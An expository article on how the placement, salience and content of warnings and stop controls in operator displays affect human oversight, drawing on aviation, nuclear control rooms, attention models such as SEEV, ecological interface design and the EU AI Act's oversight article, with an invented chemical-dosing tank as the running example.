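# Placement of safety-critical controls in operator displays and its effect on human oversight under time pressure

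## Supervising an automated system through a display

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of operating it by hand. Pilots do this when the autopilot is flying, as do power-station operators and people who oversee AI agents. They get most of their information about the system, and can take most of their actions on it, through a display. The display contains warnings, requests for permission and safety-critical controls. Safety-critical controls, such as a stop, an override or an approval, are those whose use, misuse or omission can directly cause or prevent serious harm.

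Human oversight is a person's ability to understand what an automated system is doing and to correct, refuse or stop it in time. Designers disagree about how a display can best support oversight, and the disagreement matters most when time is short. Some would put critical elements where the operator already looks, some would show the limits of safe operation directly, some would guard critical controls against hasty use, and some would rely less on human monitoring.

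In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described supervisory control as an arrangement in which an operator sets initial conditions for a computer, monitors it, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop, which means it repeatedly measures the process, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference, with no person in between. Sheridan and Hennessy saw three waves in the design of control systems since the Second World War. Designers first worked on displays and controls as such, then on the human and machine as one coupled loop, and then on processes that a computer runs and a person oversees. They thought engineers knew what they were doing in the first two waves but were "neophytes" at the third. They also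 warned that although the operator no longer controls the process by hand, the result still depends on the operator's decisions and is therefore open to errors in them.

The example used throughout is an invented plant in which an automated controller feeds a corrosive chemical into a tank of water. The controller reads a sensor in the tank and sets the speed of a pump. One operator supervises the tank from a screen that they also use for other work, mostly scheduling deliveries and filling in batch records. A "stop dosing" control halts the pump. Before each new batch, the controller waits and a "continue" confirmation appears, and the pump starts only if the operator accepts.

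### The chain behind an intervention

Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at a low reading, so the controller keeps pumping. To prevent an overdose, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose a faulty sensor rather than a real need for more chemical, decide to stop the pump, press the control, and check that the flow has fallen to zero.

Placement affects each of these links, though not always in the same direction. A warning beside the batch records is easier to notice than one in a far corner. Diagnosis depends more on which items are next to each other. If the sensor reading and the running total of chemical pumped appear side by side, the operator can see that they disagree, whereas a lone warning in the middle of the delivery schedule may catch the eye at once but leave the operator searching for the numbers. Layout affects deciding least directly, although a stop button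 right beside a warning does suggest stopping. Acting depends on reach, on the number of pages in the way and on what else the operator might hit. Checking depends on where the feedback appears. If pressing "stop dosing" closes the page with the flow meter, the operator cannot see whether it worked.

The position of controls on cockpit touch screens can affect how accurately people use them. In *The research of touch screen usability in civil aircraft cockpit*, mean error rates ranged from 0.008 at the best of three positions to 0.028 at the worst. Error rates were 0.009 in the captain's area and 0.022 in the co-pilot's. Changing the size made no significant difference. Co-pilots reach for these screens with the left hand, and the experimenters suggest handedness as the explanation. The reported statistics imply only twelve participants, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The explanation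 is still plausible, because a control in plain view can be awkward to operate by hand.

Making one step of the operator's response more reliable does not make up for failures in the others. If noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting each succeeded 95 times in 100, independently of one another, the operator would stop a bad dose about 81 times in 100. A layout that made noticing certain would raise this only to about 86. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any series of steps that must all succeed, so an experiment that measures only noticing cannot by itself show how many faults an operator will stop. Checking differs from these four steps because it gives the operator a second chance when an earlier step has failed.

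### What happens if the operator does nothing

This chain includes five kinds of display element. They look similar on a screen, often a coloured box with a few words in it, but they differ in what happens if the operator ignores them.

| Element | Function | In the dosing tank | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status indication | Shows the present state of the process | Pump speed, sensor reading | Dosing goes on as before |
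| Warning | Signals that a state needs attention | "Concentration rising too fast" | Dosing goes on, unless the controller also reacts |
| Confirmation | Makes the system wait for a person to accept or refuse an action | "Continue with next batch?" | The pump stays off |
| Override | Replaces the automation's choice with the person's | Setting the pump speed by hand | The controller's choice stands |
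| Stop | Halts the process | "Stop dosing" | Dosing goes on |

The last column matters because people can fail to take a needed action (an omission error) or take a wrong one (a commission error). Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, used this distinction to sort aviation incidents and cited human error as a contributing factor in 75–80% of aviation accidents. She observed that most safety work had tried to prevent errors and that less of it had helped people detect them before the consequences arrived, which is the purpose of the checking link in the chain above.

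In the tank, the dangerous omission is a missed stop and the dangerous commission is a mistaken "continue". Both can end in the same overdose. The judgement behind them is the same too. Let $p$ be the probability that dosing is faulty, $C_o$ the cost of an overdose and $C_h$ the cost of a needless halt. Halting is the better choice when

$$p\,C_o > (1-p)\,C_h, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_h}{C_o + C_h}.$$

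If an overdose is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, the operator should halt once the chance of a fault passes 1 in 100, whether halting means pressing "stop dosing" or refusing to continue.

A stop control and a confirmation prompt differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A running pump keeps running while the operator is busy with deliveries, so its stop control should be visible at all times, within easy reach, and operable with a single movement. With a confirmation prompt, doing nothing is safe, but the operator may quickly press "yes" without reading. Making "continue" as easy to press as "stop" therefore makes mistaken approval easier too. The prompt needs the relevant facts beside it, and perhaps a step that the operator cannot complete without reading them.

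This reasoning applies only where halting is fairly harmless. A reaction that stops halfway can be more dangerous than one that runs to its end. In such processes, a mistaken stop is itself a serious commission error, so the stop control needs some protection too.

### Cockpit levers, and two changes at once

The study of such errors began with aircraft. During the Second World War, pilots of the Boeing B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to retract the flaps. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated the problem. The two controls were nearly identical and sat side by side, and pilots used them one after the other. On the C-47 transport, where pilots did not make this mistake, the controls were apart and worked in quite different ways.

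The C-47 differed from the B-17 both in where the controls sat and in how the pilot worked them, so the comparison cannot show which difference kept C-47 pilots from confusing the gear and flap levers. Chapanis's remedy comes closer to separating the two. He fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and Walsh reports that the confusion all but disappeared. She mentions no change in where the levers sat. If they stayed in place, making them distinguishable was enough in this case, though she gives no accident counts from before and after.

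Two other psychologists, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, studied such cases systematically. In 1947 they analysed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, gathered from interviews and written reports. According to Walsh, the errors included operating the wrong control, adjusting one badly, forgetting one and being unable to reach one in time. Nearly all pilots, however experienced, admitted to some. Fitts and Jones concluded that much of what investigators called pilot error was a fault of cockpit design, and that designing and placing controls better could reduce it substantially.

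Fitts and Jones's companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), makes position look less important. The largest class, at 18%, involved instruments with several pointers or a rotating dial; misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet made up 13% of all reports. Eighteen of the 270 reports concerned position: seven involved an instrument outside the normal field of view or hidden by an object or frost, five an instrument seen at a bad angle, and six an instrument the pilot could not find in an unfamiliar arrangement. In another 19, pilots confused the manifold pressure gauge with the tachometer, which either position or appearance could have caused. The reports came from pilots asked to describe an error they had made or seen, so the counts reflect which errors pilots remembered, not how often each occurred per hour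 of flight.

The bomber levers and the instrument reports both show the need to distinguish three properties of a display element. Placement is its position on the display. Salience is how strongly it stands out from its surroundings through colour, motion or contrast, wherever it is. Information content is what the operator can learn from it. A designer can change the placement of the tank's warning by moving it from a corner into the batch records, its salience by making it flash, or its information content by replacing the word "FAULT" with "sensor reads low while pump total is high".

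If an experimenter makes the first two changes together and operators then catch more faults, the improvement may come from the new position, the flashing, or an interaction between them, such as flashing that helps only in the middle of the screen. Comparing just the old and new displays cannot separate these explanations. The experimenter needs four displays: corner and steady, corner and flashing, centre and steady, and centre and flashing. Testing the change of wording as well requires eight. Such experiments are expensive, particularly with scarce professional operators, which is one reason many studies compare a whole old display with a whole new one. Their results can justify buying the new display, but cannot show that placement made it better.

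### From fixed panels to screens

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found faults in the control room that match all three properties. The fault in information content was a panel light that showed only whether the valve had an electrical command to open, not whether it was actually open. When the light went out, the operators took the valve to be closed. Gauges for the tank that collected the escaping coolant could have corrected the mistake, but they were behind the main panel, out of the operators' sight. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, so no single one stood out.

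The misleading light was on the main panel, and moving it closer to the operators would have given them the wrong idea sooner. The accident therefore does not prove that better placement would have prevented the damage.

Older control rooms had fixed panels, where each switch stayed in the same place on the wall or desk for decades. Engineers call a control that software draws on a screen a soft control, and the operator can see and use it only while its page is open. A tank's "stop dosing" control might be three pages down, under the plant overview, the tank and the pump, so the operator must remember the route and make three correct selections before pressing it. However, a designer can also put a soft control on every page or make it appear beside a warning, which a fixed panel does not allow.

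The Flight Safety Foundation noted that crews still selected wrong switches and misread instruments after screen-based "glass cockpits" arrived, and that they now also confused one automated mode with another. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the 1947 categories of pilot error to cars and computers. It found that the scheme for control errors carried over better than the one for instrument reading, and that control errors in cars and at computers were very similar.

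### What official rules require in late 2026

The main document for American nuclear plants is NUREG-0700, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, originally titled *Guidelines for Control Room Design Reviews*. The current version is Revision 4 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, January 2026). Its 15 sections cover topics including alarms, soft controls, automation and workstations. The revision makes minor updates to five sections, including the one on soft controls, and adds a section on fitting displays and controls together so that they support reliable work by a crew.

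NUREG-0700 is guidance for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviewers, not law. Revision 3 (2020) states that a review criterion "is not a requirement", and reviewers may accept a design that departs from it. One guideline in that revision deals directly with placement, calling for a standard screen organisation across displays, with reserved areas for such things as alarms, menus and error messages. Because the guideline is about consistency, a plant could satisfy it by putting every alarm in the same corner, even one where operators rarely look.

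The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly but gives less detail about screens. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. The article does not specify where the stop button should be, how prominent it should be or how quickly a person must be able to reach it.

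Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not bind anyone yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for many high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems classed as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

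The same regulation narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, so a dosing controller sold only to optimise performance would not have one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that most of the Act's high-risk regime no longer applies to machines directly, and that the Commission must instead add the corresponding requirements, including human oversight, to the EU's machinery regulation.

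## The case for putting critical controls where operators already look

Article 14 of the AI Act lets the designer decide where to put the stop control. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have developed a detailed basis for that decision, mainly from studies of pilots. They start from the fact that people see fine detail only in a small region around the point of gaze. People move that point in jumps, separated by pauses of a fraction of a second called fixations. An operator who makes two fixations a second has 120 in a minute, and each one on the delivery schedule leaves one fewer for the tank.

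People doing a task habitually look at certain places in a certain order, called their scan path. A designer who can predict this path can put a warning on it, where the operator will come across it during ordinary work. A warning elsewhere works only if the operator remembers to check it or it is conspicuous enough to draw their gaze. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, conclude that designers must fit the arrangement of a display to the operator's attentional abilities, and that models of attention can narrow the range of layouts worth considering.

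The argument is strongest for rare faults. Operators learn from experience where things change, and a tank whose readings have stayed normal for six months gives them little reason to look at it. A supervisor can tell them to check it more often, but almost every extra check will find nothing, and people tend to drop habits that never produce results. Moving the warning to where operators already look avoids this problem because it requires no extra checks.

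### Closeness on the screen and closeness in the task

Designers also have to decide which items to group together. Wickens and Carswell (1995), in *Proximity compatibility principle*, proposed that displays relevant to a common task or mental operation should be close together in "perceptual space". Two readings are close in this sense if they are physically near each other, share a colour, use the same format, such as numbers, or are shown by a single object. An aircraft's attitude indicator, for example, shows pitch and bank with one moving horizon because pilots often have to combine the two.

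Closeness in the task is separate from closeness in the display, and *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) describes it as a continuum. At one end are integration tasks, in which a person combines several readings into one judgement. At the other are focused-attention tasks, in which a person needs one reading and has to ignore the rest. The proximity compatibility principle is that closeness in the display should match closeness in the task, so readings that people combine should be close together or look alike, and readings they use separately should be further apart or look different.

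Operating the dosing tank involves both kinds of task. Detecting a stuck sensor is an integration task, because the operator compares the sensor reading with the total pumped. Filling in a batch record takes focused attention, because the operator copies down only the pump speed. A layout that makes the comparison easier may therefore make the copying slightly harder.

People cannot fully ignore what lies beside the thing they are looking at. Andre and Wickens cite an experiment by Barbara and Charles Eriksen in which people moved a lever left or right depending on the letter in the centre of a display. Neighbouring letters that called for the same movement could speed people up, and letters that called for the opposite movement slowed them down. Both effects were larger when the neighbouring letters were closer to the central one.

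### An early test with stall warnings

Andre and Wickens tested the principle on a judgement pilots have to make quickly, which is how close the aircraft is to a stall (a sudden loss of lift). The danger depends on the combination of airspeed, bank angle and flap setting. In the first of three experiments, nine students with no flight experience saw five dials for 1.5 seconds. Three dials showed these quantities, and two were blank to add clutter. On about three-quarters of trials, the students then rated the likelihood of a stall from 1 to 10. On the rest, they recalled the value of one dial. The experimenters varied the colours of the dials and placed the three useful ones close together, at an intermediate spacing or far apart.

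The results for colour mostly fitted the principle. When each useful dial had its own colour, students took longer to judge the likelihood of a stall than with a single-colour display. In the second experiment, with eight students, giving the three useful dials a common colour made recall of single values less accurate. It also seemed to improve the stall judgements, though that difference could have been due to chance. The third experiment, with ten students, compared common and separate colours directly, and the effect again depended on the task as the principle predicts.

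The spacing results did not fit the principle. In the first two experiments, students did best overall when the useful dials were furthest apart and worst at the intermediate spacing, whichever task they were doing. Andre and Wickens traced this to the blank dials. On average, a useful dial was 9.5 cm from a blank one in the close layout, 7.7 cm in the intermediate layout and 11.3 cm in the wide one, and accuracy rose with that distance. When they removed the blank dials in the third experiment, spacing no longer made a significant difference.

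These experiments support grouping by colour and keeping useful items away from clutter, but they do not show that putting related items close together helps. They tested so few students that they could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the third showed a slight trend in the predicted direction. All the dials were also on one monitor half a metre away, so the students' eyes had little distance to travel. Spacing might matter more across a wide control desk.

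The places where operators look most are often crowded, which complicates the case for putting critical controls there. Steelman-Allen (2011) studied this conflict in *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces* by having participants steer along a flight path on a central display while watching for alerts at the side. She varied how far out the alerts appeared, how conspicuous they were and how often they came. She recommended placing critical but rarely expected alerts close to the central display and away from other items that move or change. For alerts that operators expect, she advised choosing the position by how urgently each one needs a response.

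### Layout rules, compatible controls and Fitts's law

Human-factors textbooks usually give four rules for arranging a panel:

- **Importance:** put the most important items in the best positions.
- **Frequency of use:** put the items that people use most in the best positions.
- **Functional grouping:** keep items with related functions together.
- **Sequence of use:** arrange items in the order in which people use them.

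Rules for arranging controls by importance, frequency and sequence of use can conflict when a control is safety-critical. "Stop dosing" may be the most important control on the operator's screen and the one they use least. A layout based on frequency would put "continue" in the center, because the operator presses it before every batch, and "stop dosing" at the edge. Supporters of placement on the scan path would give priority to importance, since a missed stop does far more harm than a slightly longer movement before each batch. Sequence of use doesn't settle the layout either, because it changes in an emergency. In normal work the operator goes from the readings to the batch record to "continue", but in an emergency they go from the warning to the readings, to "stop dosing" and then to the flow meter.

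Grouping by function is difficult when one reading belongs to several groups. Andre and Wickens give the example of airspeed, which a pilot combines with some instruments to navigate and with others to judge stability. The airspeed display cannot be next to all of them, but a common colour can link it to instruments elsewhere. In an earlier experiment they review, people compared the attributes of two imaginary teams. Spatial closeness and a common colour shortened reaction times equally, and using both gave no further gain.

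Controls also have to match the displays they affect, which designers call control-display compatibility. *Control/Display/Alarm Integration/Arrangement Issue*, a checklist from the consultancy ABS Group, recommends that turning a control clockwise raise the reading, that identical units have identical control layouts, and that similar controls have distinguishing features. *Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles to engineering design* stresses the last of these, defining control-display compatibility as making the arrangement and operation of controls easy to distinguish. The B-17's landing-gear and flap levers were hard to tell apart.

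If a plant's display shows four tanks in a row, their stop buttons should be in the same order, ideally with each button under its own tank. If the buttons were in a square block, the operator would have to work out which button matched which tank and could stop the wrong one. Poor placement can therefore cause operators to take wrong actions as well as miss necessary ones.

Fitts's law describes how long it takes to reach a control. Paul Fitts, who had helped to analyse the wartime cockpit errors, published it in 1954. In its original form, the time $T$ for an aimed movement is

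$$T = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance to the centre of the target, $W$ is the target's width along the direction of movement, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that experimenters measure for a given kind of movement or device. Doubling the distance adds $b$ to the time, and doubling the width takes $b$ away.

Suppose $b$ in Fitts's law is 0.1 seconds and the stop button is 2 cm wide. Moving the button from 32 cm away to 4 cm away reduces the logarithm from 5 to 2 and saves 0.3 seconds. That matters in a fast process, but an operator who has not noticed the fault may lose many seconds, so most of the benefit of good placement has to come from helping operators notice the fault sooner. Fitts's law also applies only to a target that the operator can already see and is ready to reach for, so it leaves out the time spent finding "stop dosing" when it is three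 pages down.

### Predicting where the eyes go

To put a warning on an operator's scan path, a designer has to know the path, and can record it or ask an expert. *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes NASA software that simulates people at work. An earlier version used a table of probabilities for where each crew member would look in each phase of flight, and an experienced airline pilot helped to develop the table. In it, the captain's share of fixations on the left-front window rises from 0.10 during the approach to 0.90 during the landing, with the other 0.10 on the right-front window. An instrument in the middle of the captain's scan path on approach can therefore be off it a minute later.

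Such a table reproduces a known pattern but cannot predict what will happen on a new display. Gore and colleagues replaced it with SEEV, a model that Wickens and others had developed since 2001, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. It scores each area of interest (AOI), meaning a region such as an instrument or a window, with the equation

$$P(\text{AOI}) = sS - efEF + exEX + vV.$$

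The capital letters describe the display and the task, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each term affects attention. Effort has a minus sign because people are less likely to look somewhere that takes more work to reach. Gore and colleagues scored the terms as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Scoring in the NASA software |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, $S$ | How strongly an event stands out | From 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for repeated flashing |
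| Effort, $EF$ | The work of moving the gaze there | The angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90°, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy, $EX$ | How often things change there | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, for none, low, moderate or high |
| Value, $V$ | How much the information matters | The importance of each task times the area's relevance to it, added up over all tasks |

In one example of how value is calculated, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and maintaining speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is only 0.08.

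The sum can exceed 1, so it is easier to treat as a score for an area's attractiveness than as a probability. The higher an area's score relative to the others, the more likely it is to receive the next fixation.

The dosing tank, an invented example, shows how placement changes a panel's score in the equation. All the weights are 1, and the operator is looking at the batch records. The panel of tank readings has a low expectancy (0.333) and a value of 0.6, and nothing on it is flashing. When the panel is in a corner 27° from the records, its effort is 0.30 and its score is 0.63. Moving it to within 4.5° of the records lowers its effort to 0.05 and raises its score to 0.88, an increase of about 40%.

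If a warning on the panel starts to flash, adding 4 to the score in either position, the scores become 4.63 and 4.88, a difference of only about 5%. On this scoring, placement matters most for signals that do not stand out by themselves. Making everything important flash may not be enough, however. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens caution in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that an alert captures attention, because task demands and the rest of the display also affect how noticeable it is.

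Moving the panel nearer only reduces the effort of looking at it. Putting the warning inside the batch records does more, because the operator already looks there to fill in entries and the entries change often. This helps with rare faults. Operators have almost no reason to expect new information in a corner of the display that almost never changes, and the designer cannot raise that expectancy without causing more faults or staging some for practice.

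SEEV has predicted scanning well in cockpits. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. But pilots are highly trained and follow set procedures. An operator who switches between deliveries, records and a tank may scan less regularly.

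### From looking to noticing

SEEV predicts where people look in general, but a designer of warnings needs to know whether they will notice a particular event. Wickens and other researchers extended the model to cover noticing, which is the N in N-SEEV. The extended model predicts how many eye movements a person will need before looking directly at a new signal (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, *N-SEEV*, 2009).

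SEEV moves a simulated gaze around the display until an event occurs, such as a warning light coming on. Each event has its own salience, expectancy and value. The time the gaze takes to reach the event depends on those properties and on where the gaze is when the event occurs, so it varies from run to run. To estimate a miss rate, Wickens and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each set of conditions and counted a miss whenever the gaze had not reached the event within 7.5 seconds, which is 15 fixations at two a second.

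The researchers chose these two numbers because they gave the best fit to an experiment on changes in cockpit mode displays. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports correlations above 0.95 between the model and that experiment, but these are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers had adjusted the model to the same data. A harder test was a meta-analysis of pilots' responses to unexpected events, where the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73 across six conditions. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had "no firm basis" for 7.5 seconds beyond its fit to the two sets of data. The model is therefore better at comparing layouts than at predicting an exact miss rate for any one of them.

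A much simpler calculation shows why a small change in scanning can matter so much. It is an illustration, not N-SEEV itself, and it assumes that each fixation is independent of the others. If a share $p$ of all fixations lands on the place where the signal appears, the chance that a single fixation misses it is $1-p$, and the chance that all 15 miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^{15}.$$

| Share of fixations on the signal, $p$ | Chance of missing it in 15 fixations |
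|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 |

An operator will miss about three in four signals in a corner of the screen that gets 2% of their fixations, but about one in five in a place that gets 10%. Moving a signal from the first place to the second prevents 53 misses in every 100 signals, while moving it on to a place that gets 20% prevents only another 17. Getting a warning out of a neglected corner therefore matters more than finding the perfect position for it.

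Real fixations are not independent. People often make several in the same area before moving on, which leaves fewer separate chances to find a signal elsewhere. If fixations came in groups of three, 15 fixations would amount to five separate looks, and the chance of a miss would be about 0.90 at $p = 0.02$ and 0.59 at $p = 0.10$. A regular routine makes misses less likely. An operator who looked at the warning area on every tenth fixation would never miss a signal that lasted for 15 fixations.

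The formula also overestimates how often people notice a signal, because it counts every fixation on the signal as noticing it. For a bright flash, it can err in the other direction because it leaves out signals that people catch from the corner of the eye. Better assumptions would change the exact figures, but under any of them, a signal is easy to miss if it is somewhere people seldom look.

Placement can thus improve the whole response more than the calculation in the previous section suggested. That calculation assumed the operator already noticed 95 faults in 100, which left little room to improve noticing. If the warning is instead in the neglected corner, and diagnosing, deciding and acting each still succeed 95 times in 100, the operator would stop about 22 bad doses in 100. Moving the warning to a place that gets 10% of fixations would raise that to about 68.

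### Rearranging the dosing tank

A designer who accepted this argument would first record where the operator looks during an ordinary shift, separately for scheduling and for batch records. If the operator kept looking back at the top of the open form in both jobs, the designer would reserve a narrow strip there for the tank on every page. The strip would also satisfy the guideline on reserved screen areas by O'Hara and colleagues.

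The strip would show the sensor reading and the total pumped side by side in one colour. It would have some empty space around the warning and be away from the delivery times, which change constantly. "Stop dosing" would be beside the warning on every page, with the flow meter next to it, so the operator could press the control and check the result without searching. "Continue" would be elsewhere, because it belongs to a different sequence of actions and someone reaching for "stop" in a hurry should not hit it.

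### What the view predicts

Suppose two groups of operators supervise identical tanks, with a warning that has the same words, colour and brightness for both groups but appears in the corner of the display for one and on the scan path for the other. If putting the warning where operators already look improves oversight, the second group will miss fewer stuck sensors and stop the pump sooner. The difference should be largest for rare faults and inconspicuous signals.

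People who favour showing the limits of safe operation directly would expect much less from this change. Putting the word "FAULT" at the top of the batch record may make it easy to notice, but does not help the operator find out what has gone wrong. Those who would guard critical controls also see a drawback, because a control that is always within easy reach is easy to press by mistake or without thinking. Those who would rely less on human monitoring can point out that, under the formula, an operator who gives a tenth of all fixations to the warning still misses it about one time in five. They would consider that far too often for an overdose that could kill someone, and would doubt that any layout could reduce the miss rate enough.

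Eye tracking could help test whether placement explains missed warnings, because it records where operators look. If operators missed warnings they never looked at, a better position might have helped. If they looked straight at a warning and still did not respond, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the warning's content or how closely they were attending to it.

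## The case for displays that show the limits of safe operation

The warning "sensor reads low while pump total is high" exists because a designer anticipated a stuck sensor and wrote a rule for it. If nobody wrote a rule for a cracked pipe under the dosing tank, no warning appears when the pipe cracks, and good placement on the screen cannot help. Ecological interface design (EID) starts from this problem. Its originators, the engineering researchers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, held that designers cannot foresee every fault, so the display should show the relationships that any fault would disturb.

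The idea came out of research on nuclear safety that began in the 1960s at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and first dealt with the reliability of equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) recount in *Ecological Interface Design* that researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air transport accidents. The researchers concluded that the errors behind these events arose when operators met situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. In ordinary conditions, trained operators could often make up for a poor display.

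Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish frequent events, rare events that designers anticipated, and rare events that nobody anticipated. In routine work the usual error is a slip, in which a person intends the right action but performs a different one, as when B-17 pilots reached for the flap control and raised the landing gear. In an unforeseen event the usual error is a mistake, in which the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. Well-arranged and clearly labelled controls reduce slips, but they do little to help an operator who has misunderstood what is happening.

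### A fault as a broken constraint

When a plant works normally, its design, its purpose and the laws of physics keep its readings in certain relationships, which Vicente and Rasmussen call constraints. A fault changes the plant so that at least one constraint no longer holds. An operator who can see this can detect a fault that neither they nor the designer has encountered before. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to cover every constraint that matters to the plant's goals and show all the quantities involved.

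In the dosing tank, suppose liquid flows in at 12 litres a minute and out at 10. If $V$ is the volume in the tank, conservation of mass requires (as long as the density stays the same) that

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}} = 12 - 10 = 2 \text{ litres a minute}.$$

The level gauge shows a gain of only 0.5 litres a minute, which leaves 1.5 litres a minute, or 90 litres an hour, unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, someone may have opened an unmetered drain, or one of the three instruments may be wrong. Each reading looks normal by itself. Because the level is rising, a low-level alarm would not sound even if corrosive liquid were leaking onto the floor.

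Measurement errors can hide a small leak. If each flow meter can be 2% out and the measured trend in level can be 0.1 litres a minute out, the errors could add up to 0.54 litres a minute. A gap of 1.5 litres a minute would still be clear, but a leak of 0.3 could go unnoticed. Vicente and Rasmussen list this uncertainty among the limitations of their method and call for research into how well operators cope with it. They add that designers cannot display a constraint they do not know about, and that sensors cannot measure some of the quantities a display would need, although software can sometimes calculate these from others.

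### Five descriptions of one plant

A designer using EID finds the constraints by describing the plant at several levels, from its purposes to its physical components. Rasmussen called these levels the abstraction hierarchy. The number of levels can vary, but Vicente and Rasmussen found five useful for industrial processes.

| Level | What it describes | In the dosing tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply enough water at the right concentration |
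| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Liquid in, liquid out and liquid stored; the same for the chemical |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs the plant does | Dosing, mixing, storing, draining |
| Physical function | The components, their settings and their connections | Pump speed, valve positions, pipes |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The pump is behind the tank, at floor level |

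Every level describes the whole plant. Moving down a level explains how the plant achieves something, and moving up explains why a part is there. For example, the pump is there to dose, and dosing keeps the concentration right. These links narrow the search for a fault. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example, a television repairer works out that the power supply has failed and then examines only the parts connected to it.

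Conventional displays tend to show component settings and the values the operator is trying to achieve, but leave out the levels between. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) call this the "single-sensor-single-indicator" approach, because each sensor gets its own dial or number and the operator has to work out the rest. They compare using such a display to tying a shoelace by typing commands to two robot arms while reading the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe from 15 meters away, which is close to impossible even though all the data may be there.

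The missing levels also help an operator choose an action. Vicente and Rasmussen developed their ideas on DURESS, a simulated plant in which an operator keeps two reservoirs at set temperatures while meeting a changing demand for water. Letting in more cold water to raise the level also lowers the temperature. In the dosing tank, extra water dilutes the chemical. An operator can infer these side effects from a screen that shows the flows of mass and energy, but not from one that shows only valve positions.

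### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen used Rasmussen's account of the ways people control their actions.

- **Skill-based behaviour** is smooth, practised movement that needs little conscious thought, such as sliding a pointer until it lines up with a mark.
- **Rule-based behaviour** links a familiar cue to an action, as when an operator closes the inlet because the high-level light has come on.
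- **Knowledge-based behaviour** is reasoning from an understanding of the process. An operator uses it to work out why the tank is filling too slowly.

Acting on skills and rules is fast and takes little effort, but it depends on familiarity. Reasoning can deal with new situations, but it is slow and occasionally goes badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers had more than ten times the spread. An operator deciding whether to stop a pump needs only a roughly right judgement of the leak, and an answer that is out by a factor of ten could be disastrous.

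People also prefer the easier modes even when the display does not suit those modes. In a study by Erik Hollnagel that Vicente and Rasmussen review, control engineers tended to treat a process as if it were built the way the screen depicted it. In another, by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people who judged the causes of a failure from a branching diagram, including technical experts, largely overlooked causes that the experimenters had left out.

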